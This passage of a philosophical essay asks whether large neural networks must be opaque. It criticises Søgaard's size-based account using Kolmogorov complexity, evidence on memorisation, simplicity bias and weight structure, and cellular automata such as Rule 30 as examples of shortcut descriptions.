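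Søgaard objects to Zerilli's use of linearity with a counterexample. A small Naive Bayes classifier outputs a probability, and an added rule returns "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combined model is nonlinear, because very high and very low probabilities give the same result, but anyone can understand it at once. A model therefore doesn't have to be linear to be intelligible, or even fathomable.

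The example is a successful counterexample to Zerilli's definition of fathomable models as both linear and small. It weakens his main claim, that linearity is enough to keep a large model intelligible, less because he doesn't say that only linear models are intelligible. His own classification counts random forests, which combine many decision trees and are not linear, among the intelligible models.

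Søgaard also points out that a neural network can generally be rewritten as a decision tree, so if all networks are unintelligible, many decision trees must be too. He thinks only size can explain why some trees are intelligible and others are not. He is probably right about trees, but rewriting a network as a tree can make it vastly larger. A hundred ReLU units, each either on or off, allow up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and a tree might need a separate branch for each. The network is small by parameter count and looks huge only when we count the ways its parts can interact. Zerilli attributes opacity to those interactions.

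One network in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), may be the small, opaque model that Søgaard could not find. ARC is a research organisation that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically. The network has 432 parameters, which a person could read in just over seven minutes, and it finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. After substantial effort, ARC's researchers could say roughly what five of its 16 hidden units compute, but they had not fully understood the network.

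ARC's researchers set a higher standard for full understanding than Søgaard does, since they want to derive the network's accuracy from its parameters. But the network looks opaque even by his definition, because experts could not tell by inspecting it why it gives its answers. They could tell this for a spam filter that assigned weights to 432 words, though it would have the same number of parameters. A defender of the size argument could call 432 parameters "large", but would then have to explain why the spam filter is so much easier to understand.

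### A billion weights that follow one rule

These examples suggest that size is not necessary for opacity. To find out whether size is sufficient, we can apply Søgaard's test to a different, hypothetical linear model with a billion inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Every odd-numbered input has a weight of 1, and every even-numbered input a weight of −1. The model adds up the weights of the inputs that are equal to 1.

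Reading these weights at one per second would take almost 32 years. But the output is always the number of odd-numbered inputs that are on minus the number of even-numbered inputs that are on, and someone who knows this rule can explain any output the model gives. They can also say how the output would have differed with other inputs. Switching on input number 600,000,000, for instance, would have lowered it by 1. A version with ten inputs is no easier to understand, so this model's size does not make it opaque.

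The model has no sparse solution either. Suppose 400 million odd-numbered inputs and 300 million even-numbered inputs are on. The output is 100 million, and no small set of inputs accounts for it, because every input counts equally. One sentence can still explain the output, which is the number of odd-numbered inputs that are on minus the number of even-numbered inputs that are on. A rule like this can describe any number of features without listing them, whereas Søgaard assumes in the example of the long film review that an explanation must list the features that matter.

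Suppose someone chose each of the billion weights by tossing a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for −1. This second model is the same size as the first and performs the same kind of calculation. A person would still know that it adds up weights, but could not say which inputs raise the output without consulting the list. The rule for the first model's weights fits on one line, but almost certainly no description of the second model's weights is much shorter than the full list, which takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

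The models differ in description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, makes this idea precise. Søgaard's first premise is therefore false as it stands, because a person need not become familiar with every parameter if a short rule describes them all. Size makes a model opaque only if the model also lacks a short description. A large network would be permanently opaque to people only if it had no description that a person could grasp, and a count of its parameters cannot establish that it has none.

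### Replies on Søgaard's behalf

The best reply relies on the words "upon inspection" in Søgaard's definition. Suppose an expert receives the billion weights without the rule. The first few hundred suggest a pattern, but the expert cannot confirm by reading that it continues to the end. If weight 700,000,001 broke the rule, the expert would need about 22 years of reading to find out. On this interpretation, even the rule-governed model is inference-opaque, so size alone is enough to make a model opaque.

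The reply makes the conclusion much weaker. A short program could compare every weight with the rule in seconds, and the expert could then explain the model to anyone. The model is therefore transparent if inspection includes the use of such a program. If inspection means unaided reading, a model can be inference-opaque even when somebody has found a complete and simple explanation of it by other means. Søgaard himself says that every step in a network's calculation is explicit and could be printed out, and that the only obstacle is complexity. Researchers who work on interpretability already accept that nobody can understand a large network by reading a printout, and they want to know whether some other description of it would be easier to understand.

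Søgaard could also object that the example is artificial. His test adds a property in the most natural way, and the natural way to enlarge a classifier is to let it learn more weights, not to stipulate a billion weights that follow a rule. A film-review classifier has to learn separately that "dreadful" is negative and "gripping" is positive, because no simple rule about spelling or word order would predict this. If most of what a large model learns is like this, larger models will usually need longer descriptions.

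This is a better defence, but it makes his argument depend on what training puts into the parameters, not only on how little people can remember. Researchers have to discover that by studying trained models. A language model must contain many separate facts, such as the meanings of words, and describing them would take a long list. But the model could use the same procedure for a great many of these facts, and the procedure could be described without such a list.

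A small part of a large model might also be enough to explain what it does with an individual input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), by researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere, presents a method for splitting a language model's parameters into simple subcomponents, only a small fraction of which are needed to account for what the model does with any given input. This would help explain a particular answer, but it would not be enough to explain the model in general, since different inputs involve different subcomponents and a person might still have to understand a very large number of them.

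### Trading brevity against faithfulness

Søgaard does not think that large models must remain incomprehensible. He suggests replacing a large model with a smaller approximation, and compares this to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. An approximation of a network similarly has to balance brevity, which he calls "abstractiveness", against faithfulness to the original. He proposes choosing the approximation that makes this sum as small as possible:

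total difference between the two models' outputs + λ × number of non-zero parameters in the approximation

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each parameter that an approximation keeps. Suppose the original model has three inputs, each of which is −1 or 1, and adds them up with weights of 5, 3 and 0.1. We measure the difference between the two models by squaring the gap between their outputs for each of the eight possible combinations of inputs and adding up the results. Leaving out the smallest weight adds 8 × 0.1² = 0.08 to the difference, while leaving out the weight of 3 adds 8 × 3² = 72 and leaving out the weight of 5 adds 200. The best approximation therefore drops only the smallest weight if λ is 1, and keeps only the largest if λ is 100.

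Existing methods tend to give explanations of real networks that are either short or faithful, but not both. Søgaard reports that researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance. This would still leave 350 million of the seven billion parameters, or about 11 years of reading. Saliency maps, which give each part of the input a single score for its importance, are short enough to take in, but research suggests they are unreliable. Søgaard considers it more promising to train a small model to imitate a large one. Such training has shown that much smaller models can often reproduce a very large model's behaviour.

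His formula has two weaknesses. First, it measures brevity by counting parameters, so an ordinary linear copy of the rule-governed model, with a billion non-zero weights, would receive the worst possible score even though one sentence describes it. Description length would be a better measure. Second, the formula compares only outputs. A decision tree for XOR agrees with the nine-parameter network on all four pairs of inputs, so the formula rates it as perfectly faithful on them, even though the tree, unlike the network, does no counting. When both inputs are 0.5, the network outputs 1, but a tree that asks whether each input is above 0.6 would output 0.

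Zerilli would accept a somewhat less faithful explanation. He argues that people often need an explanation to judge whether a decision was justified, for example when they want to challenge it, and that a simple account of the system's reasons can be enough for this if it tracks the system's behaviour. Such an account is not enough for someone who wants to know how the network works.

How accurate a short description can be depends on the model. One sentence can exactly describe a billion weights that alternate between 1 and −1. If the billion weights came from coin tosses, someone who spent nearly four months reading out the first ten million would still have to guess the other 990 million, and would get about half of them wrong.

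## Whether learned parameters are structured or random

Developers fill a new neural network with random numbers, so its parameters start out much like the billion coin tosses. Training then adjusts them until the model works. This does not show that the parameters have become orderly and therefore understandable, whichever of the several meanings of "random" is used.

### Three meanings of "random"

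People call something random if chance produced it, like the result of a coin toss. They also call a string of digits random if it has no pattern or, more precisely, if no description of the string is much shorter than the string itself. And they call something random if it serves no purpose, like a stray pencil mark.

These properties often go together, but not always. Twenty coin tosses might all come up heads, a result that is due to chance but takes only two words to describe. The million digits that RAND published came from chance and have no pattern, but they were useful to researchers for drawing samples.

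| | Did chance produce it? | Does it have a much shorter description? | Does it serve a purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty heads in a row | Yes | Yes | No |
| Static on an old radio recording | Yes | No | No |
| RAND's million digits | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| The phone numbers of a city's residents | Partly | No | Yes |
| The first billion digits of pi | No | Yes | Hardly any of them do |

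A trained model's parameters serve a purpose, or the model would not work, but they may still have no short description, as in the phone number example.

### Kolmogorov complexity

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, relative to a computing system f, as the number of bits in the shortest program that makes f output x. By this definition, the billion alternating weights have very low complexity.

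Most strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Shortening one of them by more than ten bits takes a program of at most n − 11 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1 such programs. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, and the share halves with each additional bit saved. If somebody finds a description of a large array that is a million bits shorter than the array, luck is not a credible explanation.

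No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, meaning the length of its shortest description. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. With a few extra instructions, it could search for the first string whose complexity is over a million bits, and print it. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Researchers therefore rely on estimates. Compressing a string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but a shorter description may exist even if every attempt to compress the string has failed.

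Description length also depends on the language. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that an encoding that gives a hypothesis a short description can always be replaced by one that gives it a long description. For a small object like the XOR network, the choice of language may determine whether the description is short or long. The choice matters much less for Kimi K3, because switching between ordinary programming languages adds at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. That program might take ten million bits, while the model's parameters take about 11 trillion.

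Sterkenburg and colleagues also give an extreme example of why counting parameters can't replace measuring description length. The function sin(ax) has only one parameter, a. But we can choose a set of points, as large as we like, on which the function produces any pattern of positive and negative values we want if we set a correctly, because the digits of a can encode the pattern.

### From "not random" to "understandable"

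The tempting argument about trained networks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can understand a random array of numbers.
2. The parameters of a trained network are not random.
3. Therefore people can understand the parameters of a trained network.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Nobody can read a blank clay tablet, but that does not mean people can read every tablet with writing on it. Scholars tried throughout the twentieth century to read the tablets in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, and failed. The argument also needs the premise that people can find and state the structure in the parameters.

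The argument also tends to change the meaning of "random" between its premises. The first premise is plausible only for arrays that have no short description. People usually support the second by saying that training is not a game of chance and that the trained model works, but those points concern the parameters' origin and purpose, not whether they have a short description.

The digits of pi show that people can fail to find a structure that is easy to state. A short program can print the first billion digits, yet they pass the usual statistical tests for randomness. Someone given a long, unlabeled stretch from the middle could study it for years and find no pattern until somebody told them where the digits came from.

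Encryption is designed to hide structure. If someone encrypts the letter "a" repeated a million times, using a sound modern cipher and a 256-bit key, the result is about eight million bits long. Its full description (a million a's, this cipher, this key) might take only a few thousand bits, but without the key nobody can tell the result from coin tosses. Despite this short description, even someone with the key has to redo the cipher's scrambling to find out why the five-millionth bit is 1.

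Computers usually generate a neural network's starting values by running a short program on a short "seed" number. So even an untrained network with a trillion parameters strictly has a short description, though nobody would call it orderly in any useful sense. Unlike a cipher, training is not designed to hide structure. But it does not reward structure that people can read either, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs.

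### Attempts to supply the missing premise

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the "Explanatory View Hypothesis", that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They define structure as compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions. They argue that the natural world is full of such regularities, which carry over into training data, and that a model can do well on unseen data only to the extent that it has learned them. A good explanation of a model that does well should therefore describe the internal steps that use these regularities.

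This is a good reason to expect structure in successful models, but not to expect that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that zipping a file does not obviously make it easier to understand. They also accept that a model may have memorised some of its answers or rely on many faulty rules of thumb.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". Its strong form is that people, given enough time and good tools, can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class. Its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but can't be translated into terms people could understand.

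This is the premise that the argument lacks, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for it. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, which is a reason to want it to be true but not evidence that it is. They also leave the class of intelligences to which it applies to be defined in later work.

Their model for such a definition is that any universal computer can imitate any other. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that explanation is universal in a similar way. But a person with enough time and paper could imitate any neural network by doing its arithmetic, and would get the right output without knowing why it was right. A proof that human understanding is universal would therefore have to show more than the ability to imitate. The weak form has a further difficulty, because an account that covers most of a model's behaviour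 may leave out the rare failures that people most want to explain.

Learned structure can also have too many pieces to understand easily. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern as real if a description of it is shorter than a full listing of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. He argues that networks learn real patterns, but often as a patchwork of locally reliable fragments. In one demonstration, he trained a network with about 700 parameters on a landscape with ripples, a central peak and a crater. A three-term formula describes the landscape exactly, but the network approximated it with many flat facets joined at the edges. The formula is a short description of what the network learned about, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

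### Is the subject matter to blame?

In the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that deep-learning models are hard to understand mostly because of their subject matter. An image model needs detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces. A language model has to deal with anything people can write about, including things that do not exist. Critics of deep learning often blame its huge matrices of numbers instead and hope that some other kind of system would be clearer. 1a3orn predicts, however, that any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its parts were made of.

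The essay compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs at the "giant inscrutable movements" in Tycho Brahe's tables of observations. Kepler used those tables to discover his laws, and 1a3orn concludes that inscrutability is a fact about our minds, not about the stars.

This is persuasive about the variety of human knowledge. Any system that can answer questions about chemistry, football and Icelandic grammar must contain a lot of information, and rewriting that information in another form will not remove it. But the comparison with Kepler assumes that there is something like Kepler's laws to find. The planets follow three short laws, but a table of every baptism in Prague in the same years would have filled as many pages as the planetary observations and yielded no such laws.

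The subject matter cannot fully explain the opacity either. A programmer can find the second-largest of ten numbers with a few lines of code, but researchers could not fully explain the 432-parameter network that the Alignment Research Center trained to do it. In that case, the difficulty came from how the network solved the problem. Translating such a network into a clear program would also show that a clearer system for the same task was possible, although that system might have been very hard to discover without training the network first.

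### Real labels and random labels

How much structure a network acquires depends on its data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained networks to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. They also trained them on the same photographs with random labels, so that a picture of a frog was as likely to be labelled "ship" as "frog". The networks could fit these labels only by memorizing them, and they did so perfectly with the same training settings. On new pictures, their error rate was 90%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same kinds of network also did well on new pictures.

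A network that has learned random labels for the CIFAR-10 training pictures is a counterexample to the claim that trained parameters always have a short description. The labels have no pattern, and each of the 50,000 carries log2(10), or about 3.3, bits. Anyone with the pictures and a description of the network could recover all the labels, so the description almost certainly takes at least about 166,000 bits.

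Networks trained on random labels can learn regularities in the pictures as well as memorise the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels and then continued training on new pictures. The earlier training helped under some conditions, because of the regularities the networks had learned, and hurt under others, because their later layers had become too specialised.

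### A bias towards simple functions

The same network can store a list or learn a rule, but it often learns a rule when there is one. To find out why, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions small enough to examine thoroughly. Each function takes seven inputs that are 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

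The researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity with a method related to zip compression, which gives repetitive strings a low score. The probability of a function appearing fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. They estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, even in a version of the network with a relatively weak bias toward simple functions.

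This tendency appears even in a single unit. Suppose a unit has two inputs that are 0 or 1, with both weights and the bias chosen at random between −1 and 1, and outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. A reader of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online introduction to this research, calculated that the probability that the unit outputs 1 for all inputs is 13/48. By symmetry, the probability that it outputs 0 for all inputs is the same. The probability that it computes "and", which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, is just 1/48.

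Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any set of 64 answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the function they had to learn was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. When the researchers weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, the networks did much worse on the simple functions. This makes it likely that the bias, and not some other feature of the networks, explains their success.

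The experiments used tiny functions, and the measure of complexity detects only some kinds of pattern, so it can differ a lot from Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with success on new data, and that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method. This is a serious objection to using the bias to explain why deep learning works, but a weaker objection to the observation that networks tend to settle on compressible functions, which is what bears on whether they are structured.

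### Weights that many models share

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for shared structure in the weights of over 1,200 models. These included about 500 vision transformers, which classify images, and 500 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a language model to a new task. In each layer, they looked for a few "directions", fixed lists of numbers that they could combine in different proportions to approximate the weights of all the models with the same design. For many collections of models, a handful of directions accounted for most of the variation in their weights.

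The researchers tested this on five vision transformers that they had not used to find the shared directions, rebuilding them from 16 of those directions. The original models classified 91.3% of images correctly, and the rebuilt ones 87.8%. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. For nine image networks of another design, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, rebuilding lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 77.9%.

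Random weights would not share directions in this way, so the result is strong evidence that trained weights contain patterns. But it mainly shows that the models resemble each other. Kaushik and colleagues report that the shared directions let them store the 500 vision transformers in a hundredth of the space. That is still as much space as about five of the original models need, and the directions are themselves long lists of numbers. Some of the collections also consist of models that developers adapted from a common ancestor, so their resemblance is less surprising. The researchers acknowledge that their mathematical analysis does not prove the hypothesis, and that controlled experiments have yet to separate the possible causes.

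### How much a parameter can memorise

Morris and colleagues measured how much patternless information a language model can hold. They trained small transformers, most with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens, each one of 2,048 possible symbols. Recording a token takes 11 bits without the model, so a sequence takes 704. If the model gives a token probability p, recording that token with the model's help takes −log2(p) bits. If the trained model gave every correct token in a sequence a probability of one half, each would take one bit and the sequence would take 64, so the model would have memorised the other 640.

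Models completely memorised datasets that were small enough to fit within their capacity. With larger datasets, the amount they memorised levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equal to the information in 36,000 of the sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

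These figures set a lower limit on how short a description of such a model can be. Suppose ten million bits were enough to describe the model that held 25 million bits of random sequences. We could then describe the sequences by describing the model and adding whatever it had not memorised, which would take 15 million fewer bits than writing them out. By the counting argument, that is practically impossible for random data.

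Later measurements give different numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter in an adapter for a language model. The figure evidently depends on the task and the training, but capacity has repeatedly grown in proportion to size.

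Real text, unlike random data, has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they had nearly reached their capacity, and began to learn reusable patterns when given more data than that, possibly because a model that cannot store every passage separately can reduce its loss only by using the same information for several passages. Large commercial models are trained on far more data than they could memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If its training data has 15 trillion tokens, that is about one bit for every 500 tokens, so the model cannot contain more than a tiny fraction of its data word for word. It still has room for a huge number of separate facts.

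### Compressing the weights without loss

To save memory, engineers have tried to compress the weights of finished models in a way that lets every number be restored exactly. The weights do shrink, which at first looks like evidence of structure. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which fixes the number's rough size, and seven give its leading digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the exponents of large language models need only about 2.6 of their 8 bits on average, because only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. The signs and leading digits hardly compress at all. *NeuralZip* (2026) found the same pattern, with 2.7 to 3.3 bits for the exponent and 6.97 of 7 for the leading digits. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026)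 reports that about 11 or 12 of the 16 bits remain in total.

The saving has little to do with what the models have learned, because most numbers of similar size share a few exponents, whether they are learned or random. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated that the exponents of random numbers drawn from a bell curve need 2.55 bits each, and measured 2.58 to 2.70 bits for the trained weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters. By this measure, noise is slightly easier to compress than a trained model.

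Trained weights may have structure that these compression methods miss, because the methods rely mainly on how often each value occurs and largely ignore how the weights relate to one another. Given a billion weights that alternate between 1 and −1, such a method would use one bit for each weight, because the two values are equally common. The result would take up 125 megabytes, although one sentence describes all the weights. *NeuralZip* also looked at exponents in groups of two or four, which saved less than half a bit per exponent, but patterns that matter to a computation may link weights in distant layers. The compression results show that the structure is not easy to detect, but they don't establish how much there is.

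### Facts with no common rule

Some of what a language model learns almost certainly has no short description. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of a thousand people. With 365 possible dates, each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so the whole list takes about 8,500. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, so no rule generates the list, and nearly all of the 365^1000 possible lists have no description much shorter than 8,500 bits. A multiplication table for the numbers up to 1,000 contains a million answers, but one short rule produces them all.

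Facts like birthdays use up a model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. For facts like these, 1a3orn is right that no other design would make the system much simpler.

But a long description can be easy to understand. People understand how a phone book works without learning the numbers in it. If a model stored birthdays in one recognisable place and looked them up with one procedure, researchers could explain any of its answers about birthdays by pointing to the procedure and the entry. The first premise of the tempting argument is therefore too strong, because people can understand a process that uses a patternless array if they know how the process uses it. They would not be able to understand a model whose procedures were as irregular as its facts.

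### Random leftovers in an orderly function

Weights can also look random even when the function they compute is orderly, because training removes only as much of the initial randomness as the task requires. For example, a linear network with two weights in sequence, y = a·b·x, has learned y = x once a·b = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this.

The pair the network ends up with depends on its starting weights. If the training example is x = 1 and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, the loss changes with a at the rate (ab − 1)b and with b at the rate (ab − 1)a. Each small step of gradient descent changes a² and b² by almost the same amount, so a² − b² stays nearly constant. From a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the weights move to about 1.554 and 0.644. From a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, they both move to 1. The two trained networks compute the same function, but their weights differ because they started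 from different random values.

Larger networks have this freedom in many places. In the XOR network, for instance, we can double the weights into the first hidden unit and halve the weight out of it without affecting any output. An exact description of the weights has to include all such arbitrary details, which a description of the function can omit. The extreme case is the simple functions that Mingard and colleagues found in untrained networks, where every weight was random.

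Many of the digits in a large model's weights also seem to make little difference. Morris and colleagues mention that engineers can reduce language models to fewer than two bits per parameter and keep much of their usefulness. A description that ignored the less important digits could be far shorter than any exact copy, but it would get some outputs slightly wrong, and someone would have to decide how much error to accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a similar maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision".

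## Shortcut descriptions and what makes them explain

A shortcut description lets someone predict what a system will do with much less work than running the system step by step. A description can be short without saving any work. For example, someone who has the key to an encrypted message must still redo the cipher's scrambling to find out why a particular bit is 1.

For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 100 × 101/2 = 5,050, in three operations, and would still take only three for the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000.

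Temperature is also a shortcut. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and nobody could follow all their collisions. But if someone heats a sealed tin of air from 300 to 330 kelvins (27°C to 57°C), one division, 330/300, is enough to work out that the pressure rises by a tenth. Unlike the formula for the sum, temperature leaves some questions unanswered, such as where any given molecule is.

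### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Cellular automata are simple enough to show exactly where shortcuts come from. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

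Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours was 1, which is the XOR function again. After one step, a cell's left neighbour is the XOR of the cell's own starting value and that of the cell two places to the left. Its right neighbour is the XOR of the same middle cell and the one two places to the right. The second step XORs these two neighbours, so the middle cell counts twice and cancels out. After two steps, a cell is therefore 1 if exactly one of the two starting cells two places away was 1. Repeating the argument gives the same rule for four steps and cells four places away, then for eight, and so on.

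We can find a cell's value after 1,000 steps by making six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. The value depends on only 64 of the starting cells, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Running the rule step by step would take about half a million updates of single cells.

Rule 30 looks no more complicated. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour was 1. Starting from a single 1, the column of cells below it begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and never seems to settle into a repeating pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (2019) reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in this column are 1. He ran many statistical tests on the column and tried to train a neural network to predict it, but found no pattern.

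The direct way to find the nth cell of the column takes about n² updates. Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions, one of which is whether every method needs at least about n steps. He expects that somebody could find a method that takes fewer than n² steps, but doubts that anyone could find one that takes fewer than n.

A single term in Rule 30 causes the trouble. If we keep track only of whether numbers are odd or even, the rule adds up the three cells and then adds the product of the middle and right ones. Without that product it would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts much like those of Rule 90. Wolfram gives one that finds any cell in the column next to the centre by counting the zeros at the end of the row's number in binary. The product is nonlinear, and it stops the contributions of different cells from cancelling neatly.

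The question about Rule 30 was still open in October 2026, when Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an independent project, listed all three prize questions as unsolved. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column cannot eventually become constant, but does not settle whether it eventually repeats a longer pattern.

Rule 30 has a short description. Eight bits specify the rule, so a tiny program can print a billion cells of the centre column, and the column's Kolmogorov complexity is very low. But the program still has to run the rule step by step. Similarly, a model's training code and data together describe its weights, but computing the weights from them takes far more work than running the finished model. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, likewise found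 that one way of writing a sequence may use fewer terms than another but take more work to evaluate.

### Processes that are their own simplest description

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can significantly reduce the work of predicting its behavior. He suspects that Rule 30 and many natural systems are irreducible. Proving this for any of them is hard, because a proof would have to rule out every such method, including those nobody has thought of.

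The philosopher Mark Bedau made a related idea precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if people can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. His example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. One starting pattern has only five live cells but grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down, which people learned by running it. Every step follows from the rules, so a weakly emergent property need not be mysterious.

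The neuroscientist David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, earlier described a similar possibility for the study of intelligence. A Type 1 theory, in his terms, states what a system computes and why, separately from the steps it uses. For example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, has one Type 1 theory and several algorithms. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it by acting together and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

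Marr offered protein folding as a candidate for a Type 2 theory. As a protein folds, only a few of the possible interactions between its parts matter at each moment, but those few are decisive. If most of the interactions become crucial at some point, a theory that leaves any of them out will fail. In 1977, the most promising research therefore simulated the whole process in detail.

Since 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, has provided a kind of shortcut for protein folding by predicting the final shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold. It is not a Type 1 theory, because its tens of millions of parameters do not amount to a reason for the shape that a person could state. But it shows that a process may have a shortcut even if nobody has found one. Marr made the same point about Type 1 theories, and regarded his two types as the ends of a spectrum.

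Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is useful for the cases in between. In Dennett's view, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing them in full, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. The description may be imperfect. Suppose a picture of 900 dots shows black and white bars, but noise has flipped nine dots. Naming each flipped dot takes about ten bits, so a few words about the bars plus about 90 bits for the exceptions can replace the 900-bit listing. Someone else might leave out the exceptions and accept the nine errors. Dennett thinks either choice can be reasonable.

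Dennett also uses the Game of Life, but to make a more hopeful point than Bedau. A glider is a five-cell shape in the game that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without updating any cells, that a glider will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. The prediction fails if something gets in the glider's way, and Dennett says that people who predict at this level do so "sketchily and riskily".

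Even Rule 30 has partial shortcuts. From the second step on, every row of its pattern begins 1, 1, 0 at the left edge, and this makes the fourth cell flip at each step. It is 0 after every even number of steps and 1 after every odd number, so we know that it will be 0 after a trillion steps. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler followed the boundary of the region with such repeating stripes for 524,288 rows and found that the region covers about three quarters of the left half of the pattern. But the stripes do not reach the centre column.

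A coarser description can sometimes make a system predictable when a detailed one doesn't. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) replaced blocks of neighbouring cells in cellular automata with single cells and looked for simpler rules for the blocks. Some automata that seem irreducible cell by cell were predictable at this coarser level, but Rule 30 was one of the few for which they found no coarser rule.

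### What a description of a network could shorten

The claim that a network has a short description may be about its list of weights, the function it computes, the step-by-step record of its runs over many inputs, or just one behaviour. The XOR network is small enough to illustrate all four.

| What the description shortens | Full version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| The list of weights | Nine numbers | A rule that generates the numbers, if there is one |
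| The function | A table of four answers | The output is 1 if exactly one input is on. |
| The record of runs | 15 operations for each of four pairs of inputs, or 60 in all | h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 cancels a count of two. |
| One behaviour | The 15 operations for the inputs 1 and 1 | h2 switches on and cancels the count. |

Explaining one aspect of a model does not guarantee that we can explain the others. The untrained networks that Mingard and colleagues studied often computed very simple functions, even though their weights were completely random. A decision tree for XOR gives the same four answers as a neural network for XOR but goes through different steps, so a description of the function fits both, while a description of the steps fits only one. Someone who can explain why a chatbot refused one request may have no idea why it refused another.

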